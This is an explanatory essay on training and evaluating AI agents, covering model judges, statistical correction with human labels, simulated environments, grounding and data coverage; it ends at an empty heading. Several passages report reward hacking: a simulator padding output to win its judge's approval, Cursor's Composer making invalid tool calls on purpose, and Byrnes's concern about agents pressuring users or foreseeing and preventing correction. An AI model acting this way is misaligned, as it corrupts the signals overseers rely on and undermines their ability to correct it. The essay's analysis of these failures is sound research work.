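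Lambert's rule of thumb is that human reviews have high noise and low bias, while model reviews have low noise and high bias. Averaging many reviews reduces noise but not bias. If a model judge slightly prefers long replies, a reward model trained on 10,000 of its comparisons will learn that preference. Researchers have found that model judges favour longer answers, answers with lists, their own answers and answers in a particular position. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that most existing systems nevertheless treat the judge's output as the truth or apply only rough corrections.

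Model judgements also contain noise. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that, in 43% of the pairs of answers one judge compared, the judge gave each answer at least a 20% chance of being the better one. A dataset that stores only one verdict per pair doesn't show which verdicts were close.

High agreement with people doesn't make a judge safe to use. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with the true verdict 85% of the time can put a system's average score 15 points too high or too low. It can score one system too high and another too low, so without further information it can reliably rank two systems only if their true scores are more than 30 points apart.

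A judge weaker than the systems it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A gets those 80 and 5 more right, and system B gets those 80 and 10 more right. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A matches it on 95 questions (the 80 that both got right and the 15 that both got wrong) and B matches it on only 90, because B is right on more of the questions that the judge got wrong.

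A developer should therefore compare the judge with people on the specific task before relying on it. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test for deciding when a model can replace human annotators, because no standard procedure existed.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

If people have rated a small random sample of the same outputs, the developer can also measure the judge's bias and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea. Suppose a judge approves 80% of the shop's 10,000 replies. People also rate 200 of them, and their approval rate on those 200 is 12 percentage points lower than the judge's. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 replies is 80% − 12 points = 68%.

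In general, with N outputs that only the judge has rated and n that people have rated too, the estimate is the judge's average on the N outputs minus the average difference between judge and people on the n outputs. Its variance is

σ²(f − Y) / n + σ²(f) / N

where f is the judge's score, Y is the human score and σ² is the variance. The second term is tiny when N is large. The precision therefore depends mainly on the first term, which is small when the judge's error is about the same on every output. A judge that is always exactly 12 points too generous would need hardly any human ratings, while a judge that is too generous on some outputs and too harsh on others needs many.

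Suppose that people would approve 68% of the shop's replies, and that two judges each approve 12 percentage points more than that. The first wrongly approves 16% of the replies and wrongly rejects 4%. The second wrongly approves 12% and wrongly rejects none.

| Method | Estimate with 95% margin of error | Human ratings needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% ± 0.8 points | None, but the estimate is wrong |
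| 200 human ratings alone | 68% ± 6.5 points | 200 |
| First judge, corrected | 68% ± 6.0 points | About 230 |
| Second judge, corrected | 68% ± 4.6 points | 400 |

The first judge's 10,000 ratings add only as much precision as about 30 extra human ratings. A worse judge could make the estimate less precise than the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the machine ratings a weight that depends on their quality. For the first judge, the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the margin of error to 5.6 points. Getting the same margin from human ratings alone would take about 270 of them. If the judge's ratings are useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human ratings.

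The 200 replies have to be a random sample. If the supervisor rates only replies from conversations that ended in complaints, the judge will probably appear to overrate replies more than it does in ordinary conversations, and the correction will be too large.

Dorner and colleagues calculated that any such correction can reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. This limit holds however many machine ratings are available. They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated system is at its task, so in that case the judge can at best halve the number of human ratings.

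For example, suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge also makes 100 mistakes. Even if the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, it also rejects 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are unjustified and the saving is at most a factor of 1.8.

Actual savings were usually smaller. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, the savings factor stayed below two except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the factor was still below two when the judge was weaker than the system under test. The maximum saving is larger when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system, the maximum is a factor of eight.

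This result applies to estimating a system's average score in an evaluation. It doesn't limit how much a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed for training, so it doesn't contradict the three- to tenfold reduction that Ye and Benton found. A judge that scores every reply 12 points too high gives a wrong average but still ranks each pair of replies correctly. In training, however, the agent can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem that evaluation avoids because the answers are fixed before the judge scores them.

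### Dividing the work between people and models

A developer can have people check the items that the judge is most likely to get wrong, rather than a random sample. Lambert reports that later studies of AI feedback got the best results by sending difficult examples to people and most of the data to a model. Some early studies found that model feedback could completely replace human feedback for chat alone, but this worked less well once the tests also included reasoning.

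The difficulty is knowing in advance which items are hard. A judge can pass on the items it is unsure about, but Dorner and colleagues point out that this can introduce a new bias if the judge is unsure more often about some systems than others.

Liu and colleagues instead used disagreement between an agent's own runs. In this version of their method, the expert is still available after training. The agent attempts each new task eight times, and if at least 60% of the attempts end the same way, the system returns that answer. The expert gets the remaining tasks with the highest mutual information and corrects the decisive step in each, while the agent retries the others alone. In 14 of 16 settings, this method beat an agent that reviewed its own work and retried up to ten times, by 11.6 points on average. In most settings, it also did better than sending whole tasks to a stronger model at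 the same cost. The refund agent would have to make its eight attempts with a simulated customer.

Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the agent misreads the returns policy in the same way every time, all eight attempts will agree and the case will never reach the expert. A judge that is confident but wrong causes a similar problem. The shop can guard against this by having people review a random sample of the items the system did not send them.

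Suppose the shop sends the 1,000 most doubtful of its 10,000 replies to supervisors, who approve half of them. The judge approves 85% of the other 9,000. On a random 200 of those, supervisors' scores average 10 points lower than the judge's, so the corrected approval rate for the 9,000 is 75%. The overall approval rate is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 75% = 72.5%. Without the 200 random reviews, the shop would have calculated 81.5%.

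## Simulated data

The shop can trace, review or follow up a refund conversation only after a customer has written in. It may wait years for enough examples of a rare problem, such as a parcel that contains someone else's order. A simulator can produce thousands of such conversations in a day, but the agent then learns how the simulator responds, and real customers and order systems may respond differently.

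### What computes the next state

After every action, a simulator has to work out the next state (what is now true) and the next observation (what the agent sees). Simulators do this in four main ways:

- A physics engine solves equations for forces, friction and contact. Robot developers use such engines, often alongside real runs.
- A written program changes a database. When the agent refunds $20, the program updates the order, and a lookup 30 steps later shows the refund.
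- A trained model predicts the next observation after learning from recorded transitions, as Meta's Code World Model does for Python programs.
- A prompted model has no special training. It reads instructions, perhaps with an example, and improvises. If the agent looks up the order, the model has to work out from the conversation so far that $20 has already gone out.

| Simulator | Cost | Consistency | Range |
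|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | High to build and calibrate | Follows its equations, even where they are wrong | Physical systems with known equations |
| Program with a database | Someone has to write each one, but it is cheap to run | Keeps every change | Only the actions its author coded |
| Trained model | Thousands to millions of recorded transitions, then a model call per step | High where fixed rules apply, lower in open-ended settings | Settings similar to its training data |
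| Prompted model | Little to set up, then a model call per step | May forget or contradict earlier events | Almost anything a prompt can describe |

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey simulators for text-based agents in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*. They recommend writing the simulator in code when the rules are fixed and someone can write them down. For open-ended settings, they prefer a trained model if there are enough recorded transitions and a prompted model if there are not.

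Prompted models have particular trouble with changes that leave no visible sign. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give the example of an agent that deletes a file. The command may print nothing, but an attempt to open the file many turns later should produce an error. Their system, Trace2Env, stores the state explicitly. It uses old traces to build a fixed "worldbook" of how the environment behaves, and keeps a separate record of what is true in the current run. A language model proposes each reply and a list of changes to the state, and an ordinary program checks the changes before saving them. Keeping the worldbook separate from the record also stops facts from other runs from carrying over. An old trace may show how a terminal displays a file, but that doesn't mean the file exists in the current run.

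In seven environments, Trace2Env's replies were closer to the real ones than replies from ordinary prompting. In two text games, the agent's actions were also more likely to remain valid when Long and colleagues replayed them in the original game.

### The argument for simulation

Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that agents should do most of their learning in a simulator trained on real data. Yang's premises are that real interaction is slow, expensive or irreversible, that simulators are cheap, and that skills learned in simulators carry over to the real world.

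Real interaction can be slow in fields such as machine-learning engineering, where one action can mean training a model for days, and science, where checking a result can take months. Some actions also can't be undone. An agent that practises on a live account could move somebody's money.

Delay also makes reinforcement-learning data stale, and reweighting old records corrects for this only up to a point. If each update multiplies an action's probability by 1.1, an action that started at 0.5% reaches 59% after 50 updates, and an old record of it gets a weight of about 117 (1.1^50). A few such records can then dominate the update. Common algorithms limit the weights to prevent this, but with very old data the limit can remove most of the learning signal.

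Many agents don't face these obstacles, however. Cursor's coding agent gets responses from users within an hour, and a unit test takes seconds. Yang accepts that reinforcement learning already works well where agents can practice easily, so this premise is a stronger reason to simulate the 30-day refund outcome than a coding task.

Simulators may also be expensive to build. A query to a trained model costs far less than a laboratory experiment, and thousands of queries can run at once, but training the model requires records of real experiments, which are scarcest where experiments cost the most. Yang acknowledges this shortage in science and engineering and calls for laboratories and engineers to log their work systematically.

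It is least certain that skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world. Yang criticises hand-written simulators for their simulation-to-reality gap and expects models that learn from real data to narrow it. Those models also make mistakes, which an agent can learn to exploit. A simulated website may look identical to the real one but only approximate the payment system behind it. Yang proposes letting the agent act in the real world occasionally and using the results to correct both the agent and the simulator.

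The paper's experiment doesn't test this premise. It shows that the training error of video models keeps falling as they grow from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. This is evidence that larger models fit the data better, but not that agents trained in them perform better outside the simulation. Yang's conclusion that learned simulators are "the only scalable path" also seems too strong for software, where a program can often serve as the simulator.

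### Improvised training conversations

Simia is a test of the cheapest option, a prompted model. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, started with about 1,500 airline and 3,500 retail trajectories and turned them into 90,000 new ones, an average of 18 per seed. The process has four steps:

1. A language model checks that each seed trajectory completes its task, makes sense and has the right format. Seeds that fail are dropped.
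2. A program builds a prompt from the list of tools, the company's rules, the required format and one seed as an example.
3. GPT-5 or o4-mini writes a complete new trajectory in one go, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the tools' replies.
4. A program repairs formatting errors and removes trajectories that use tools that don't exist.

None of these steps checks the tools' replies against a database, because there isn't one. In one example, an agent asks for the details of a customer called Nina Cho. The simulator has no profile for her, so it makes up a street address, date of birth and credit card. Invented details do little harm if they stay consistent, but if the simulator miscalculates a refund, the agent is trained on the error.

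Li and colleagues fine-tuned several models on these trajectories and tested them on τ²-Bench, a revised version of the test with the water bottle and the pet bed. A 32-billion-parameter model raised its average score on airline and retail tasks from 36.9 to 58.9, ahead of GPT-4o at 54.2. It was less reliable over repeated attempts, completing 61.7% of retail tasks in a single attempt but only 38.6% in all three attempts. A 70-billion-parameter competitor scored 63.2% and 46.5% on the same two measures.

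Some of the improvement probably has little to do with simulating the environment. GPT-5 and o4-mini, which score 67.6 and 63.2 on the same test, also wrote the agent's side of the training conversations, so the smaller model was partly learning to imitate stronger agents. Having more data also helped, as an 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.8 before training, 35.7 after training on the seeds and 49.3 after training on the simulated trajectories.

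In a separate experiment, o4-mini simulated the environment live during reinforcement learning and decided whether each attempt had succeeded. This added little on τ²-Bench, raising the 8-billion-parameter model from 49.3 to 51.0 and a 7-billion-parameter one from 40.1 to 42.8. It helped more with office tasks, where the 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 42.6 to 49.6, compared with about 44.7 after training in the original office environment. Li and colleagues suggest that this was because the simulator's error messages were more helpful. The original program returned a fixed failure message, while o4-mini gave specific reasons, such as a meeting overlapping with a lunch break.

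The customers in τ²-Bench are simulated too. GPT-4.1 plays them, so a score of 58.9 measures how well the agent serves a language model in a simulated shop. The seeds also came from simulated conversations, and it seems no real customer took part at any stage.

### A thousand coded environments

A language model can also write the simulator once, as a program, instead of generating each reply itself. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to build 1,000 such environments from a list of 100 popular website names. For each one, GPT-5 described a service, such as an online shop, and wrote ten tasks its users might want done. It then designed a database to support those tasks, filled it with sample records, and wrote the tools and the code that checks the result. If a component failed to run, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times.

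The average environment has 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code. The whole process cost $57.09 per 100 samples, or roughly $570 for the full set. When two language models inspected 100 environments, one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%, though the bugs blocked only 14.0% and 11.5% of tasks, respectively.

Wang and colleagues trained agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 526 of the coded environments. They trained other copies on the same tasks and tools, but GPT-5 improvised the tools' replies. The agents trained in coded environments did better on all three benchmarks at all three sizes. In five of the nine comparisons, agents trained with improvised replies did no better than agents without this training.

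Wang and colleagues credit the consistency of the programs, but another of their experiments points to the grading. In the main runs, a language model graded each attempt after seeing what had changed in the database. They also tried grading without that information, and grading by code alone. These are the average scores over the three model sizes:

| Training | BFCLv3 (calling functions) | τ²-Bench (customer service) | MCP-Universe (real online tools) |
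|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 improvises the replies | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Coded, model grades without database changes | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
| Coded, code grades alone | 60.2 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Coded, model grades with database changes | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

On the first two benchmarks, coded environments were no better than improvised ones when the grader couldn't see the database changes. Much of the coded environments' advantage therefore seems to come from giving the grader facts to check, which improvised environments can't do because they have no database. Grading with code alone also worked poorly, because bugs in an environment can make a good attempt look like a failure.

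The number and variety of environments matter too. A 4-billion-parameter agent became much worse when trained on only 10 environments, but improved when trained on 100 and improved more with 526. EnvScaler, another set of 191 coded environments, raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's τ²-Bench score from 26.4 to 39.4, more than Wang and colleagues achieved. However, it lowered the agent's BFCLv3 score from 53.8 to 36.8. Its designers started from existing tasks, which may overlap with those in τ²-Bench.

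### When trained simulators are reliable

A program can't cover everything a web search might return, and a prompted model may predict the results incorrectly. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training on real transitions improved a model's predictions in five text environments. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real next state exactly. They also let agents act inside the trained simulator, replayed the same actions in the real environment, and divided the resulting success rate by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means that actions chosen in the simulator succeeded as often as those chosen in the real environment.

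| Environment | Exact predictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Exact predictions, trained 7-billion-parameter model | Replay ratio, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | Not tested |

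Exact matching is a strict standard, especially in TextWorld, where many sentences can describe the same room, so the replay ratios are more informative. The trained model was reliable in worlds with fixed rules but not in WebShop, because it couldn't predict the results of product searches. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A shop could likewise give its simulator real product listings and simulate only the customer.

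Open-ended environments also need more data. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20,000 trajectories in the three rule-governed worlds, but was still rising at 160,000 examples for software tools. Results also depend on which agents supply the data. A SciWorld simulator trained only on GPT-4o's trajectories had a replay ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which makes mistakes that GPT-4o rarely makes. Training on the same number of trajectories from four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio to 0.81, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.87 to 0.75.

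A simulator can also help an agent after training. In WebShop a purchase is final, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout before buying and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but with up to ten it was 29.4%. More checks give the simulator more chances to wrongly predict that a good purchase will fail.

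All five "real" environments in this study are benchmarks, and several are simulations written as programs. The replay ratios therefore measure how well a trained model can imitate another simulator. A real shop would probably be harder to imitate than WebShop.

### Simulated practice before real practice

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DreamGym, a three-part system that combines a trained simulator with reinforcement learning.

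The experience model is an 8-billion-parameter language model that simulates the environment. It was trained on public trajectories that another model had annotated with explanations of why each action led to the next state. It describes a web page as a short list of buttons and links instead of reproducing the page's code. Before each prediction, it reasons about what the action is likely to do.

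The replay buffer at first stores only real transitions and later stores simulated ones too. At every step, the experience model looks up the most similar transitions and uses them as examples.

DreamGym's task curriculum generates variations of the tasks with the highest reward variance, since the agent sometimes completes these tasks but still has something to learn from them. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, the variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half of the attempts succeed, 0.11 when one in eight does, and 0 when all succeed or all fail. A cap on the share of new tasks keeps the original ones in the mix.

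Chen and colleagues compared training in the real environment, in DreamGym alone, and in DreamGym followed by a short period in the real environment. These are the success rates for one 8-billion-parameter agent:

| Training | Real steps taken by the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena (imitation websites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
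| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Combining simulated and real training gave the most promising result. Across three agents and two training algorithms, it beat real training alone in 9 of 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld and was at most 1.2 points behind in the others. It used a sixteenth as many real steps. But the zero in the table excludes the real transitions used to train the experience model. In a separate test on WebShop, 10,000 of these were enough for an agent to exceed 50%. DreamGym therefore reduces the need for new real data, but a company with no records could not start with it.

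On WebArena, agents trained only in DreamGym had success rates of 9.1% to 14.5% according to the paper's results table, although its text gives rates above 30%. The table's figures are still better than the 4.8% to 7.3% for agents trained in the real environment, where training is difficult because the websites are slow and hard to reset.

Removing any one of DreamGym's three parts lowered its success rate on WebShop, from 63.9% to 59.2% without the replay buffer, 57.3% without new tasks and 55.8% without the experience model's reasoning. Skills carried over between WebShop and WebArena, but much less from either to household tasks. Chen and colleagues argue that a training environment only has to be varied, informative and right about causes and effects, not perfectly realistic.

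### Simulators that make practice harder

*Qwen-AgentWorld*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), is the largest test of that idea. The team trained two simulators, with 35 and 397 billion parameters, on more than 10 million real trajectories from seven domains: tool calls, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. It trained the simulators first to predict what environments return, then to reason before predicting, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward good predictions.

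In that last stage, a language model judged most of the predictions, and the simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its output because they raised its score. In response, the team based a tenth of the reward on programmed checks and tightened the judge's instructions.

The team's own benchmark uses a judge to compare 2,170 predictions with what the real environment returned. The larger simulator scored 58.71 out of 100, practically tied with GPT-5.4, the best of the general models, at 58.25. Training clearly helped the simulator, which had scored 54.74 before it. Search was the hardest domain, with a score of 37.82. The benchmark gives the simulator the correct history before each prediction, so it doesn't measure how errors build up over a long run.

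The Qwen Team then used the larger simulator to train a 35-billion-parameter agent in 4,000 simulated office and computer environments of a kind absent from the simulator's training data. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. Training with a general model, Qwen3.6-Plus, instead of the specialised simulator gave lower scores of 66.7 and 47.8.

The team writes that it aims to create situations that real environments rarely produce, not to save money. For example, a developer can instruct the simulator to return incomplete results so that the agent has to ask again. The simulator can also generate a fictional world for a search agent. Because the answers exist only in that world, the agent has to search for them instead of relying on its memory.

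A search agent trained with such controls scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine. This is surprising, because search is the domain that the simulator imitates worst. The agent may have been learning how to search rather than learning facts, so invented pages did little harm. The two agents also differed in both the search engine they used and the difficulty of their practice. A program that hides some of a real engine's results might therefore provide part of the same benefit.

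The simulator needs a detailed description of the starting state, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* identifies this requirement as the main bottleneck. Without such a description, the simulator's predictions become less accurate and the agent gains less from training. To simulate refunds, the shop would have to supply the customer's orders, the delivery records, the stock levels and the returns policy before each conversation begins.

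## Grounding and coverage

Data is grounded when it depends on the facts. For example, a simulated refund conversation that starts from a real order depends on what the customer bought. If a language model makes up the order, the conversation is the same no matter what the customer bought. Grounded data can still have poor coverage, meaning that it leaves out most of the situations an agent will meet.

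### A test for grounding

Grounding is the degree to which a training signal depends on the facts. A signal is grounded in a particular fact if changing that fact, and nothing else, would change the signal. The supervisor gave the lamp conversation 2 out of 5 because the agent never asked for a photograph. The score would still have been 2 if the shade had been intact and the customer had been lying, so it is grounded in what the agent asked but not in the condition of the lamp.

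Keeping everything else the same matters because a signal can correlate with a fact without being grounded in it. Suppose a supervisor gives low scores whenever the customer is angry, and angry customers often get the wrong refund. Low scores will then tend to accompany wrong refunds. But if the agent had paid the right amount to a customer who was angry about a late delivery, the score would have been just as low.

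A judge can be accurate even if its approval doesn't depend on the replies. If 90% of an agent's replies are good, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time. A judge that approves 80% of good replies and 20% of bad ones is right 80% of the time. The agent can learn only from the second, less accurate judge, because the first gives every attempt the same reward.

Realism, or resemblance to real data, is a separate property. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) measures it by showing 360 people a user's past messages and two possible next ones, and asking which one the real user wrote. A simulated complaint could pass this test even if the order, the lamp and the crack were all invented.

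A simulated user can also judge search results accurately without behaving like a real user. *AutoSim* (2026) had a language model play someone using a conversational search engine. Ranking search systems by the model's relevance judgements gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the official judgements from NIST, the US standards institute (rank correlation up to 0.91, where 1 means the same order). But the model's messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never found the passages that real users' queries found. A developer could use this simulator to compare search systems, but an agent trained on its messages would practise on unusually wordy users.

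Each of the four kinds of data is grounded in some facts and not in others:

| Kind of data | Refund example | Depends on | Does not depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence record | A disputed charge within 30 days | What the customer did | Whether $20 was fair |
| Execution trace | The order lookup and the refund | What the database and tools returned | Whether the database was right |
| Human review | The supervisor's score | What the supervisor saw and knew | Later events |
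| Simulated data | A model's complaint about a lamp | The rules, records and examples behind the simulator | Anything about real customers that these leave out |

Grounding in one fact can easily be mistaken for grounding in another. In the shopping study with 200 people, participants rated the honest and misleading chatbots almost the same before they learned the outcome. Those ratings were grounded in how the conversation felt, but hardly at all in whether the product was suitable. Hindsight simulation makes a rating depend on the product's features, to the extent that the simulator represents them accurately.

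A well-grounded record can also mislead. The retention figures in the refund log were correct counts, but they depended on which customers the agent had picked as well as on the effect of the refunds.

### Learning from the next state

Execution traces record what the environment did after each action, which provides a grounded signal without anyone having to judge the action. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), from Columbia University, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College, turns this signal into a reward. The agent first attempts tasks, and the system records each situation, action and next state. The same model then reads a situation and an action, reasons about what will happen, and predicts the next state in words. A separate embedding model, which converts text into numbers that represent its meaning, compares the prediction with the actual next state.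 The reward is 1 if the two are close enough and 0 otherwise.

Many next states are too easy to predict to be useful. The researchers therefore trained another model on a tenth of the data, had it predict the rest ten times, and kept only a tenth of the cases it consistently got right.

They tested the method on household tasks in ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on customer service in τ²-Bench with an 8-billion-parameter one. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

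| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for the right format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on next states | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Reward for predicting the next state | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reward for completing tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Prediction first, then completing tasks | 87.9 | 43.7 |

The format-only control shows that the gain came from learning to predict rather than from extra practice with the format. On τ²-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%, although call validity was not part of the reward. But a model that can predict what an action will do may still choose the wrong action, and on household tasks, training on prediction alone was far less effective than rewarding task completion.

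The comparison with the real next state also has to be reliable. When a language model judge scored the predictions from 0 to 1 instead, success on ALFWorld fell to 3.6%, below the untrained model's rate. The judge sometimes rewarded predictions that exploited its weaknesses.

A language model simulates the customers in τ²-Bench, so the agent's predictions there are partly grounded in that model's behaviour. The customer-service gains might be smaller with real people.

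### The argument for learning from experience

The reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that grounded signals should largely replace human judgement in training. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Imitating people can't take AI far beyond human ability, and developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong agent.
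2. If people judge an action before seeing its consequences, the agent can't discover better strategies that those people undervalue.
3. An agent connected to the world has plenty of grounded signals to learn from, such as costs, exam results and heart rates.
4. Users can steer the agent by influencing which signals count.
5. Training data has to keep improving as the agent does, and a fixed procedure for producing synthetic data soon falls behind.

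"Welcome to the Era of Experience" predicts that agents will learn mostly from their own experience, and that this data will eventually far exceed human data in scale and quality.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that experience can take a system beyond its human examples. But no program can verify a refund decision the way a proof checker verifies a proof. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement-learning systems, such as those for chess and Go, did not move from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones.

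The premise about human judgement is more about when people judge than whether they do. Silver and Sutton count a person's report that a cake tasted good as grounded, but not an expert's opinion of the recipe. The shopping study supports this distinction, because people could tell the two chatbots apart only after they learned what they had bought.

But people can often recognise a good idea they would not have had themselves, so Silver and Sutton go too far when they write that agents trained on human judgement "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". A supervisor who would never have thought of posting the customer a new $8 shade can still see that it beats a $20 refund. These agents are limited by what reviewers can recognise, which may be well above what reviewers can do themselves.

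They also list measurements from a materials simulator as possible grounded rewards. By the test above, the simulated strength of an alloy is grounded in the simulator's equations. If the real alloy were weaker than the equations predict, the reward would stay the same.

### Who chooses the consequences?

The world supplies plenty of signals, but they aren't labeled as success or failure. *Echo* (2026) makes this point about agents in open-ended work, which gather a lot of experience but have no automatic way to tell whether a change they made was what the user wanted.

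In the refund example, the better action depends on how much the shop values keeping a customer. Suppose that 30% of customers leave after a $20 refund and 10% leave after a $60 one. The larger refund costs $40 more and keeps an extra 20% of customers. If the shop values a retained customer at $150, that benefit is worth an average of $30 per refund, so the agent should pay $20. At $250, it is worth $50, so the agent should pay $60. The consequence records are identical in both cases, and neither valuation includes what is fair to the customer.

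Silver and Sutton propose a reward with two levels. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into one number for the agent to raise. The user also says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the network combines the measurements. A small amount of human judgement could then guide a large amount of learning.

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give such agents safe goals, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this doesn't solve the problem. An agent can raise a step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, and raise reported satisfaction by pressuring the user. If every available combination of signals rewards something harmful when pursued hard enough, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

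*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a reward that slightly confuses a means with the goal can cause severe misalignment in some environments. The risk arises when the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can repeat the means often. Suppose the shop gives its agent 1 point for a fair refund and 0.1 for each request for a photograph, because photographs help to settle claims. An agent that asks for a photograph eleven times and never settles the claim earns 1.1 points, while an agent that gives a fair refund at once earns only 1.

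Silver and Sutton anticipate this objection and argue that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error, as they do when employees game a target, though they concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Cursor corrected its reward this way after Composer began making invalid tool calls on purpose. Byrnes agrees that such corrections work today. He disagrees with Silver and Sutton about future agents that plan well enough to foresee a correction and prevent it, and Cursor's experience can't settle that.

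The premise about synthetic data is a stronger objection to fixed datasets than to simulation. DreamGym, for example, keeps generating new tasks that its agent completes only some of the time. Silver and Sutton themselves want agents to plan with a model of the world and keep correcting it from experience. Real experience is also slow, which they say may limit the pace of AI's self-improvement. It includes only the situations an agent has met and the actions it has tried.

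### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how well the data represents the situations and actions the trained policy will meet. The usual measure is the ratio between how often the new policy meets a situation and how often the data contains it. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) gives the formal version, which counts each situation together with the action taken in it:

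C = max over s and a of [ μ_π(s, a) / μ_D(s, a) ]

Here μ_π(s, a) is how often policy π meets situation s and takes action a, and μ_D(s, a) is how often that pair appears in the data. The maximum gives the worst gap. If C is 1, the data has the same mix of situations and actions as the policy's own work.

Suppose the shop's old agent rarely asked for photographs, so only 50 of its 10,000 records (0.5%) involve a photograph too blurred to show the damage. The new agent always asks, and 20% of its conversations include such a photograph, which is 40 times the old rate. In 10,000 conversations, the new agent would handle 2,000 of these cases, but the shop has only 50 records of them to train it on.

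If a tenth of these cases end in a dispute, an estimate of that rate from 50 records has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With 2,000 records, the margin would be 1.3 points. The shop could count each of the 50 records 40 times to match the new mix of cases, but the whole log of 10,000 would then give only about as much precision as 1,160 equally weighted records.

The gap can be larger for a particular action. Suppose the best response to a blurred photograph is to ask for a short video, and the old agent did this twice, in 0.02% of the records. If the new agent does it every time, the ratio is 20 ÷ 0.02 = 1,000.

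*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out what such ratios mean in theory, using a theorem that Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021). Suppose there are S possible situations and H steps in each run. To find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible, it is enough to have a number of records proportional to

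S × H² × C / ε²

where C is the ratio for the best policy. By this bound, a ratio of 40 calls for 40 times as many records as a ratio of 1. If the data never contains something that the best policy does, C is infinite, and in the worst case no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data.

The theorem requires only data that covers the best policy, whereas most earlier results required data that covered every policy. The shop therefore needs no records of unreasonable refunds that a good agent would never pay. But nobody knows the best policy in advance, so, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, developers can't calculate C exactly and have to estimate it.

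Similarly, according to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), further training on a language model's own attempts can succeed only if the original model already gives enough probability to good responses. Eight attempts at a task will include at least one success only 0.8% of the time if the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving it, but 57% of the time if the chance is one in ten. This may partly explain why the robot hands never improved in the 43 positions where they had not succeeded at the start.

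### What simulation can fill

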